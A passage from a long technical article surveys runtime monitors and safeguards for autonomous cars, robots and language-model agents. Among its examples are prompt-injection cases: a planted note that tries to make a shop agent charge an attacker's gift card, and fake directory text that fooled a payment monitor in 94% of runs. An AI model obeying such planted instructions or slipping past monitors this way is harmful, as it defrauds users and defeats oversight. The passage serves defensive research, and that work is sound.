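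More data won't correct this, because they change only q, not the formula. Engineers can add another unknown, the probability c of a second miss after a first. The formula for two tries then becomes q × c, and in this fog the car would estimate c at about 69%, whereas independence implies 15%. But engineers will add c only if they suspect the dependence before deployment.

They could also assume nothing about dependence. Missing every time can't be more likely than missing the first time, so the miss rate is at most q. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds of this kind for security rules with uncertain parts, such as a detector of personal information that sometimes fails. The bounds hold whatever the correlations, and the paper reports a better balance between security and usefulness than earlier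 methods achieve. For the braking car, though, the bound is 15% in fog and 8% in clear weather, which is too high to show that the car meets a 1% limit. That would take some evidence about how the misses are related.

### An underwater robot that rechecks its plan

Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, applied run-time verification to a simulated underwater vehicle. The vehicle inspects six chains that hold floating wind turbines in place, and uses a water jet to clean any that marine growth has covered. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail or, very rarely, cause catastrophic damage. The vehicle should clean as many chains as possible, but the probability of mission failure must not exceed 5%, and the expected energy use must not exceed what is left in the battery.

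Each plan specifies which of the remaining chains to clean and which to skip. The vehicle checks the plans again before every cleaning attempt, using what it has observed so far. At the third chain, all eight plans that included cleaning it met the requirements, and the vehicle chose the one that cleaned the most chains. The attempt failed, which used energy and raised the estimated failure rate, so only seven plans were still acceptable. A second failure left five, and the next attempt succeeded. By the time the vehicle was cleaning the last chain, it had cleaned three others, skipped one and found one that needed no cleaning.

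Zhao and colleagues calculate ranges where most earlier work used single estimates, because these models are often non-linear and can amplify a small error. In the braking car example, suppose experts disagree about whether q is 6% or 10% in normal conditions, and each guess counts as 100 observations. After 15 misses in 100 tries, the estimate of q lies between 10.5% and 12.5%. The chance of missing both of two independent tries is then between 1.1% and 1.6%, so the car is over the limit whichever expert was right.

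Catastrophic damage needs a different method because the vehicle has never caused any, so there are no events to count. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the initial guess. Zhao and colleagues ask for only a few statements about the damage rate, such as an 88% probability that it is below some very low value and a 10% probability that it is up to about ten times that value. They then calculate the lowest and highest estimates that any guess consistent with those statements could give. Time without an accident still counts as evidence, because the chance of having no accident in time t at rate λ is e^(−λt).

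One simulated mission shows how the decisions change, but not how often the vehicle would stay within the 5% limit. The number of plans also doubles with each additional chain, so the vehicle considers 64 plans at the first of six chains and would consider about a million at the first of twenty. The model checker uses nearly all the computing time.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) describes an earlier experiment that used formulas worked out in advance, with data from 49 missions as the initial guess for the fiftieth. The bounds on the results narrowed as the mission went on. All the data came from simulating a Markov chain with chosen probabilities, so the experiment could show that the estimates improve but not what happens when the chain is the wrong model, as with dependent misses in fog.

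### Monitoring assumptions

Some assumptions are conditions that are either true or false, such as "the car ahead never brakes harder than 0.5 g", and a monitor can check these directly. The hard part is knowing which conditions the proof needs and whether the car can observe them.

Seshia's introspective environment modelling starts from the requirement φ. Engineers try to calculate the weakest condition on the environment under which the system meets φ, since a stricter one would cause needless alarms. They express this condition in terms of what the system's own sensors can measure, so that a monitor can check it during operation. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly derive conditions on a network's outputs.

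If the braking car's detector works from 45 metres and the gap must stay above 5 metres, the car has 40 metres in which to stop. At 80 km/h, ignoring delays, this requires a friction coefficient of at least 0.63. A monitor can't check this condition in advance, because the car can't measure friction until it brakes. But the car can measure its speed, so engineers can assume friction could be as low as 0.5 and solve the formula for speed instead. Under that assumption, the car can stop in time from any speed up to 71 km/h. It then has to keep to that limit on dry roads as well, unless some other signal shows that the road is dry. Wipers that are switched off, for example, would wrongly indicate a dry road on black ice.

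A monitor is also software, so it can have bugs. Copilot, a language that NASA uses for monitors on experimental drones and rovers, lets engineers write conditions over streams of sensor readings. A simple monitor might average the last five temperatures and switch the heating on when the average falls below 18 degrees. Copilot translates the monitor into C. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that proves, for each monitor, that the C program gives the same outputs as the original on the same inputs.

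They built it in just under a year, and it found several bugs in Copilot itself. Some were memory errors and others produced incorrect C code. For example, the C version of a function that returns a number's sign gave 1 for zero, where the original gave 0. The proof makes it much more credible that the monitor does what its author wrote but, as Scott and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the author wrote the right condition.

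### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can't write a condition for every situation that might confuse a camera network, but they can use a detector of unfamiliar inputs, which works without such conditions. In a typical design, the detector records the network's internal values on the training images, measures how far the values for a new image lie from the recorded ones, and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

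Any such threshold produces both missed alarms and false alarms. The guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to the taxiing network TaxiNet works in a related way, and their published figures allow a rough count of both. The guard let through about two-thirds of the wrong headings and rejected about 11% of the images the network had classified correctly. This count is slightly unfair to the guard because it includes small errors near the boundary between two categories, which the guard was not built to catch. It still shows that many errors can get past a monitor that improves the system overall.

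False alarms are a bigger problem when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of those but raises a false alarm on 5% of the rest, only about 2% of its alarms are genuine. If the car brakes or hands over to the driver at every alarm, few people will want to use it. If engineers raise the threshold, the detector will miss more unfamiliar images. Requiring several alarms in a row removes many false ones, if the false alarms occur independently.

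Engineers also can't reliably tell from an image's unfamiliarity whether the network will get it wrong. The network may easily detect a vehicle painted in an unusual colour, yet misjudge an ordinary-looking scene because of how the vehicles are arranged. To guarantee anything about the car, engineers need to know how large the network's errors are.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a list of past errors into a bound on the next one. Suppose engineers test the camera on 99 images with known distances, and the 90th smallest error is 3 metres. Then the error on the next image has at least a 90% chance of being 3 metres or less.

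The argument requires only that the 100 errors, old and new, are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and therefore within the bound. In general, the next error is no larger than the k-th smallest of n earlier errors with probability k/(n + 1). This holds whatever the size of the network or the shape of the error distribution, which makes the method attractive for systems that use cameras, where proof is difficult.

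The 90% is an average over all the sets of 99 images that the engineers might have collected. The bound from one particular set may cover 86% of future errors, or 94%. More calibration images reduce this variation.

It also applies to only one image, while a car uses dozens as it approaches an obstacle. A bound that fails one time in ten will probably fail at some point during the approach. Engineers can instead record 99 complete approaches and take the largest error from each. The 90th smallest of those 99 errors is then a bound on the largest error in the next approach, again with 90% probability. Only the approaches have to be exchangeable, so errors within an approach can depend on one another in any way, which avoids the problem with the two tries in fog.

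Distribution shift breaks that condition. Suppose the calibration images come from clear days and fog doubles every error. The 3-metre bound then holds only where the error on a clear day would have been 1.5 metres or less. If half of the calibration errors were that small, the bound covers about 50% of errors in fog. The car would still report 90%, because the calculation does not depend on the weather.

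Robust versions allow for a shift of limited size. One way to measure the size is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distribution of errors in use is within ε of the calibration distribution, coverage can fall by at most ε. For a shift of up to 5%, engineers can use the 95th smallest error, which covers 95% before the shift and at least 90% after it. For a shift of 9%, they need the largest of the 99 errors. At 10% or more, this method gives no finite bound, because the bound would have to cover every possible error before the shift.

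*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) cites a 2024 paper on robust conformal prediction for requirements written in signal temporal logic, the language φ is written in.

The guarantee depends on choosing ε well. In this example, fog that doubles every error changes the probability that an error stays within 3 metres by 40 percentage points, far more than the 95th smallest error allows for. Engineers have to choose ε in advance, and camera images alone can't confirm the choice during the journey. The images may show that the scene has changed, but not how wrong the distance estimates have become. The car can also cause a shift itself if it brakes earlier because of the bound, since it will then approach obstacles differently from the cars that supplied the calibration data.

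### Learning models of AI agents

Engineers can write down a car's equations of motion, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code, sending messages or operating a household robot. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes run-time monitoring as the most mature way to verify agents. The most common safeguards are fixed rules about individual actions, but monitors in recent work use a Markov model learned from the agent's behaviour, which lets them act on what the agent is likely to do several steps later.

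*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for too long. The method counts how often one combination of these facts follows another in recorded runs. The model checker PRISM then calculates the probability of staying safe from the current situation. If that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor adds a warning to the language model's instructions or stops the robot.

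The test used GPT-4o mini on simulated household tasks. Without a monitor, the robot behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping it whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but it completed only 10.4% of tasks. Issuing warnings at the same threshold was much more useful, with unsafe behaviour in 14.1% of cases and 47.7% of tasks completed. The monitor was also fast enough to be practical. A fresh calculation took 430 milliseconds, and storing the answer for each situation in advance reduced this to between 5 and 28 milliseconds for models with up to 16 situations.

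Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Apollo, the driving software mentioned earlier, which contains no language model. They measured how far in advance the monitor warned of a traffic violation or collision in seven scenarios, and how often it warned on safe runs.

| Warn if the probability of staying safe is below | Warning time across scenarios | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
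| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting at which the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so it is little evidence that the monitor can tell safe runs from dangerous ones. At the setting without false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. The other four came more than 6 seconds before, which is an advantage over a rule that reacts only when a violation is imminent.

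The method has a statistical guarantee that the calculated probability is close to the true one, but the experiments used too few runs for it to apply. Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs. For an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and about 100,000. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts include everything relevant to what happens next. If the robot is more likely to forget the stove after an interruption, and no fact records interruptions, more runs won't correct the model.

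ProbGuard repeatedly checks the current situation, but always against a model that Wang and colleagues learned before deployment. If the agent's developer replaces the language model, the old counts describe a different agent. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes a system that updates its model of the agent as the agent works. The system records every step and adjusts the probabilities, and the model checker Storm periodically recalculates the results. AgentGuard's model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choices from their outcomes, so Storm can calculate the highest probability of success over all possible choices.

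Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. If the expected number of steps to a fix becomes very high, the agent is probably stuck in a loop, and a monitor could stop it before it uses up its budget. So far AgentGuard is a proof of concept, with no measurements of how well its predictions work. Developers still have to define the states by hand, and rechecking the whole model may take a lot of computation for complicated agents.

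Agents also face attackers, who may hide instructions in a web page or an email. A model learned from ordinary runs contains few or no such cases. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested monitors on recorded attacks from existing benchmarks and concluded that a monitor's value depends as much on what the log contains as on what the specification language can express. A rule against sending confidential data to strangers is useless if the log includes the message but not where its contents came from.

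### World models that a verifier can check

In all these methods, people decide what the states are, and only the probabilities change during use. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents learn the states as well. The agent would build a world model, a learned description of how its surroundings respond to its actions, in a form that a model checker can analyse. It would keep refining this model and checking its own behaviour against the requirement, and would estimate how far the model can be trusted in each part of the environment.

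Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must not hit workers or other robots. It has trained mostly in the main corridor, and its model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is fast and safe, but forklifts use it. Because the robot has little data from the shortcut, the verifier should mark that route as uncertified, whatever the model predicts. If traffic patterns change elsewhere and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier can reject risky changes to the robot's behaviour or direct the robot to collect more data.

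For changes that the environment model can't represent, such as a blocked corridor, a language model would write a new description of the environment as a program for a model checker. The checker would return any counterexamples, the language model would revise the program, and the robot would try out the result and gather new observations. This is the cycle of proposing and checking that Zheng and colleagues recommend, applied to the environment model.

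Parts of this system already exist. Researchers can learn world models with a measured error, and safe policy improvement allows a change in behaviour only if the change is an improvement under every model that fits the data. But Delgrange acknowledges that current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the data never change, and that safe policy improvement needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general environments. The paper is a research agenda and contains no experiment on the complete system.

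Comparing the generated program with the real world is probably the hardest part to automate. A program that leaves out the forklifts will pass the model checker easily. Only observations of the shortcut would expose the omission, and the robot can't collect many of those while the verifier keeps it away.

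## Placing a verified safeguard around the learned component

Rechecking a model during operation helps only if the model describes the learned component well, which it may not do in conditions such as fog. Some engineers instead surround the component with a safeguard, a verified mechanism that blocks or overrides its unsafe actions. If the safeguard always acts in time, safety doesn't depend on the component's behaviour, so engineers don't need to verify the component. It can be a network of any size, or one whose supplier keeps its workings secret.

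Suppose a neural network decides when the braking car speeds up and slows down, while a separate sensor correctly measures the gap to the car ahead. Engineers can then prove that the car keeps its distance using only a rule for when to brake and an equation for the stopping distance. They can check both by hand, and the proof holds even if the network always commands full acceleration.

### The Simplex architecture

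The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it ran. Simplex combines an untrusted controller, which performs well but has no guarantee, with a simple trusted controller and a switch that chooses between them. In the car, the trusted controller might do nothing except brake as hard as possible.

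The switch has to act while recovery is still possible. Call a state recoverable if the trusted controller, taking over there, would keep the car from ever violating φ. The switch then works as follows:

1. It reads the gap and the speed.
2. It calculates the worst state the car could reach before the next check, whatever the network commands.
3. If the trusted controller could still recover from that state, the network stays in control until the next check.
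4. Otherwise, the trusted controller takes over at once.

A car that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, because the network keeps control only when nothing it could do before the next check would make recovery impossible. The argument doesn't depend on the network's weights or training data. The switch is software too, so its code needs the kind of proof that Scott and colleagues produce for monitors.

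At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with brakes that slow the car by 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds, the car needs

20 × 0.1 + 20²/(2 × 8) = 2 + 25 = 27 metres

to stop. To stay 5 metres away from a stationary car, it must start braking at 32 metres. The switch has to act slightly earlier because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the network can accelerate the car by up to 3 m/s², the threshold is about 35 metres.

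On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 2 + 50 = 52 metres to stop. A safeguard verified for the dry road could wait to brake until the stationary car is 32 metres away, and the moving car would then hit it at about 46 km/h. The proof would still be correct, but only for a dry road. If engineers verify the safeguard for the wet road instead, it brakes 25 metres earlier than necessary on a dry road.

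*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes the switching logic as the key challenge in designing such a system, because engineers must separate safe states clearly from unsafe ones. A formula is enough for a car braking in a straight line. For more complicated machines, software can compute the reachable set during operation and switch when that set touches an unsafe state. In *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues use invariant sets, which a system can always remain inside, to switch safely among several controllers. In a system with several components, each can have its own switch. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each switching rule from the component's assumptions about its environment.

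Engineers can even use a backup controller that they haven't verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the controller's output at run time. The backup controller repeatedly proposes a complete plan for reaching safety. If the plan passes the check, the system stores it and lets the main controller continue. If it fails, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, the system provably prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks, although the networks sometimes output unsafe commands. The check still needs a correct model of how the aircraft move.

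Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently once it has taken over. A single false alarm would leave the car with a controller that can only brake. Their design returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network on what went wrong. Engineers have to set the threshold for returning control well above the one for taking over, perhaps 50 metres compared with 35, or the two controllers could alternate several times a second.

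### Shields

A shield lets the learned component choose actions and blocks only those that could lead to a violation. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a model with a finite number of states. They first mark every state that violates the requirement. They then mark every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeat this step until they find no more. When the system runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. An unmarked state always has at least one allowed action, since otherwise the engineers would have marked it.

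For example, a car might be approaching an obstacle along a row of squares. On each turn it lowers its speed by one, keeps it or raises it by one, and then moves forward that many squares. It crashes if it runs out of squares. At speed 3 with one free square ahead, even braking moves the car two squares, so every action ends in a crash and the engineers mark that state. At speed 2 with four free squares, speeding up would move the car three squares without a crash, but would leave it in the marked state. The shield therefore blocks that action while a crash can still be avoided, and allows the car to brake or keep its speed.

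If there are other cars on the road, the calculation has to cover everything they could do, so a cautious model of traffic produces a shield that blocks many actions. Some shields block an action only if the probability of a later violation exceeds a limit. Engineers can also use a shield during training to keep a program that learns by trial and error from making dangerous mistakes. The main obstacle is the number of states. A model with ten quantities that can each take 100 values has 10^20 states, far too many to mark one by one.

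### Control barrier functions

For systems that move continuously, engineers can replace the marked states with a formula. Let x be the state of the system and u the command, and let the state change according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive in the states they want to stay in and negative elsewhere. It is a control barrier function if, in every state they want to stay in, some command within the machine's limits satisfies

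∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. The inequality lets h fall quickly when it is large, but more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. If h starts positive and every command satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative.

For the car approaching a stationary one, a natural choice is the distance left over after a full stop, ignoring the delay:

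h = d − τ − v²/(2a).

Here d is the gap, v the speed and a the strongest possible deceleration. With α(h) = γh, the inequality becomes a limit on the car's acceleration:

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s on the dry road, with γ at 1 per second, the limits are as follows.

| Gap | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|
| 60 m | +4 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 |
| 40 m | −4 m/s² |
| 30 m | −8 m/s² |

The safeguard passes on the network's command unchanged if it is within the limit, and otherwise substitutes the closest command within the limit. The car therefore slows gradually, while the Simplex switch does nothing until about 35 metres and then brakes fully. But the gentler safeguard intervenes sooner, and at 40 metres it already requires half the available braking. With γ at 4, the car could hold its speed until 35 metres and would then have to brake much harder.

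This safeguard, too, fails on the wet road. At a gap of 30 metres, h is zero, and even under full braking at 4 m/s² h still falls at 10 metres per second. No available command satisfies the inequality, so h is not a control barrier function there.

### Adapting to the road

An adaptive safeguard starts with a range of possible values for a quantity such as braking strength, narrows it with measurements, and always acts on the worst value that remains. Suppose engineers know that a car's brakes can slow it at a rate between 3 and 9 m/s². At first the safeguard must assume 3, which requires a gap of 74 metres at 20 m/s. If half a second of full braking then lowers the speed by 4 m/s, with a measurement error of at most 0.2 m/s, the true value lies between 7.6 and 8.4, so a gap of 33 metres is enough. If the speed falls by only 2 m/s, the value lies between 3.6 and 4.4, and the car needs 63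 metres.

This is safe only if the true value lies in the starting range, the error stays within its limit, and the road hasn't changed since the measurement. Engineers usually have to assume a maximum rate of change. If braking strength can fall by at most 0.5 m/s² each second, a measured value of 7.6 guarantees only 5.1 after five seconds, and the required gap grows to 46 metres. On a patch of ice, braking strength falls faster than the assumed limit. The measurements are also hard to obtain, because gentle braking doesn't show how much harder the car could brake. To confirm that the road allows 7.6 m/s², the car has to brake that hard, and few passengers would accept that every few seconds.

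A safeguard can instead use a statistical estimate, such as a range that contains the true value with 99% probability. Its guarantee then holds with at most that probability, and only if the measurements come from the road where the car is about to brake.

### Checking what an AI agent is about to do

An agent built on a language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software, for example to issue a refund or delete a file. A program between the agent and its tools can check each request and refuse it before the tool acts on it.

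*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the program prompts the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or make the language model reconsider its plan.

In tests by Wang and colleagues on simulated household tasks, a robot without rules carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The Apollo driving software, when given rules, obeyed traffic laws every time in eight scenarios where it had previously broken them. For an agent that writes code, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. On inspection, the researchers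 judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one stop in six was unnecessary.

These results show that the language can express useful rules, but they are only weak evidence that the rules would catch unforeseen dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote them from descriptions of the risks in the tests. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 71% of the household hazards and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

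AgentSpec also doesn't require its rules to act while recovery is still possible. When the vehicle ahead is closer than 10 metres, one driving rule changes the distances the planning software keeps. With the dry-road brakes described above, a car 10 metres from a stationary vehicle can avoid hitting it only below about 43 km/h. The rule may be sensible in slow traffic, where the planner also brakes on its own, but it has no proof like the one for a Simplex switch.

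### What the proofs for agents cover

Two other systems do include proofs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the rules in Lean, the proof assistant used for the braking system. Their program allows a call only if

(some permission applies) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check fails with an error).

Missing information therefore leads to a refusal. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues prove that every call the program allows satisfies the policy, whose meaning they define in temporal logic, separately from the program. In one example, a shop's agent reads a planted note with instructions to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard refuses because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the customer's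 account.

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy as a Python program, along with the formal constraints the program must satisfy. An existing verifier, Nagini, then tries to prove that the program satisfies the constraints, and the model revises its work if the proof fails. The user has to confirm that the constraints express what they wanted.

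Both proofs depend on facts supplied from outside the proof. In VeriGuard, a language model reads the agent's text and fills in the policy's inputs, such as the recipients of an email. If the model misses a recipient, a correct policy can approve a forbidden message. LeanGuard takes its facts from the shop's database and its own record of earlier calls, so a claim in a planted note doesn't count as evidence. But in the experiments, a separate model call simulated the customer's confirmation, and a mistake in that call could count as consent the customer never gave.

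Facts can also change between the check and the action. A program could refuse every call that relies on outdated facts, but *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) treats many such refusals as needless, because a change in the facts doesn't always make the action wrong.

The proofs also don't show that the rules cover everything harmful. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes, about its own rules, that a checker that always gives the same answer for the same input can still enforce an incomplete policy. Sankar and colleagues translated only the parts of each company policy that a check on tool calls can enforce. Harmful text needs no tool call, so attacks that aim to produce it still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel cases with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it. Translating a policy from ordinary language into logic also introduces errors, which proofs about the resulting rules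 cannot reveal.

### Safety gained and work lost

The systems' developers report the following results. VeriGuard's figures in both columns are averages over four kinds of attack on an agent that uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| System and test | Harm, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, household robot | 0–79% of hazardous tasks → 0% | 58.6% → 54.3% |
| LeanGuard, customer service | At least 33 forbidden calls → 0 | 72.7% → 70.9% |
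| LeanGuard, direct attacks | 57.9% successful → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| VeriGuard, four kinds of attack | 51.9% successful → 0% | 42.1% → 63.3% |

The zero for forbidden calls is limited evidence of LeanGuard's benefit, because the same policy defines forbidden calls and blocks them. Without LeanGuard, such calls changed data in 28 of 1,390 conversations (2%). As a broader measure, a language model judged the conversations against the original company policies and found violations in 9.7% of them without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. However, the judge made mistakes and was one of the five models being tested.

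In the LeanGuard test with direct attacks, the agent had permission to read records but not to change them. This restriction blocked most attacks, but also most of the legitimate work that required changes. Telecom tasks rarely require changes, and on those tasks the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1% to 2.4% with almost no effect on ordinary work.

VeriGuard's results provide little evidence about the value of its proofs. A plain language model that judged the agent's actions also reduced successful attacks to zero, although the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, successful attacks reached zero before they added formal verification.

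Task completion depends heavily on what the safeguard does after it detects a violation. When VeriGuard ended the whole task at the first violation, the agent completed no tasks. Blocking only the offending action raised completion to 38.1%. Telling the agent which rule it had broken and asking for a new plan raised it to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks then succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. The figures in the table come from combining the explanation with a block on the offending tool call. LeanGuard's agents also completed more tasks when refusals included an explanation. Refusals without one reduced task success to 68.9%, a statistically significant loss, while the smaller loss with an explanation could be due to chance.

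Independent evidence is scarce. The developers of AgentSpec, LeanGuard and VeriGuard tested their own systems, mostly on test sets that other researchers had built. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which proposes no enforcement system of its own, tested some checks on agents' actions and found no statistically significant effect. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a few simple checks can increase task success, because a forbidden change to a database may make the task impossible to complete. The two findings are compatible if checks mainly help agents that often make irreversible mistakes.

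*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* comes closest to an outside test, since it applied an existing monitor, unmodified, to runs that other researchers had recorded. Five general rules, such as requiring approval before a payment, flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. In banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, they flagged 97.4% of attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. A narrower rule, which flagged only payments to recipients who had not appeared in earlier account data, flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for a general payment rule, but it also detected fewer attacks (70% compared with 79.2%). The agents never ran with the monitor in place, so the false alarms indicate how often it would have interrupted them but not how many tasks would have failed. According to the paper, the general rules are suitable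 for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions automatically.

### When no safe fallback exists

A safeguard also needs a safe action to take, and stopping isn't always safe. One of the traffic violations in the AgentSpec tests was a car that stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane instead of changing lanes. An aircraft can't stop in flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its fallback is to roll and pull up, which works because there is usually free air above. Phan and colleagues also applied their design to an artificial pancreas, where both too much and too little insulin can harm the patient.

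A safeguard can do damage by blocking a tool call. If an agent cancels a flight and the safeguard then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight. In the medical part of the LeanGuard tests, the safeguard blocked the agent from registering patients, so tasks that began with registration failed. The people who write the rules have to consider whole sequences of actions, as engineers do when they compute a shield.

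Sometimes a fallback exists only if the safeguard acts before any danger is visible. On the wet road at 20 m/s, the car has to start braking 57 metres from a stationary vehicle, so it can't stop in time if its sensors detect vehicles only within 45 metres. As with the monitor that couldn't measure friction, the safeguard has to limit the speed even on an empty road, which reduces the performance that engineers chose the learned controller for.

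### When the safeguard relies on the same perception

The Simplex proof depends on a separate sensor measuring the gap correctly. In a car that relies on cameras, the switch may have to use the same network as the controller. If that network misses the car ahead, the switch treats the road as empty and leaves the controller running. Engineers can allow for a 10% distance error by braking earlier, but no margin helps when the network fails to detect a vehicle at all. The design that Zheng and colleagues propose for vehicles with large models is also a Simplex architecture and has the same problem.

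Giving the safeguard a radar removes its dependence on the camera, but engineers then need evidence that the radar is reliable. If the radar mistakes a bridge or a road sign for a stopped vehicle, the car brakes unnecessarily. If heavy rain affects both sensors, they may fail together. Engineers can therefore do without a proof about the learned controller much more easily than without evidence about the safeguard's sensors.

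For an AI agent, the record of earlier calls and their results serves as the sensor, and attackers can sometimes write to it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested such an attack on the rule about unfamiliar recipients. Planted text that looked like a directory entry made the monitor accept the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs it would otherwise have flagged. When the monitor accepted only answers to lookups the agent had actually made, all the tested attacks of this kind failed, with no added false alarms. This restriction would not stop an attacker who controls the directory itself.

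## Guarantees for advanced AI, and the case against them

Most safeguards enforce rules that people wrote in advance, such as a minimum gap between cars or a ban on payments to strangers. An AI system that designs medicines or runs an electricity grid could do harm in ways nobody thought to list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some level of risk, developers should have to show that such a system is safe and quantify how safe it is. The paper's 17 authors include Wing, Seshia, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the last two among the best-known researchers to warn about advanced AI.

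### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has the same parts as ordinary verification. A world model takes the place of E and describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification takes the place of φ. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it does. As with a safeguard, the AI can be a network that nobody understands.

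The world model has to cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, including effects on people. To check a rule about outcomes, such as one that forbids a laboratory system from causing a poisoning, the verifier needs a model of how chemicals act on the body. It would not need that model to check a rule about outputs, such as a ban on printing the formula of a known poison.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives an example of a rule about outcomes. In simplified form it is

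P(somebody is harmed with the AI in control, but would not have been if it had done nothing) < 1/10,000.

No sensor can check this rule, because only one of the two histories happens, so they can be compared only in the model. Somebody also has to define "harmed", and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that people will disagree about borderline cases.

They accept that each part can be more or less rigorous and grade the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked.

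| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
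| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts | Automated search for failures |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Written by AI in parts that people have audited | The same search, using the AI's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
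| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | As 7, with a known measure of what a finite run has missed |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. Falsification in a simulator is at level 4, and the reachability proofs for cruise control are at level 9. But if the world model is at level 1, even a level 9 proof would apply only to a simulator that nobody understands.

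The paper generously rates the world models that engineers build by hand for aircraft and self-driving cars at level 4 or 5. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound abstraction of physics. The traffic models in the braking examples have no such proof, so by the paper's own definitions they would reach level 3 at best.

### Why testing might not be enough

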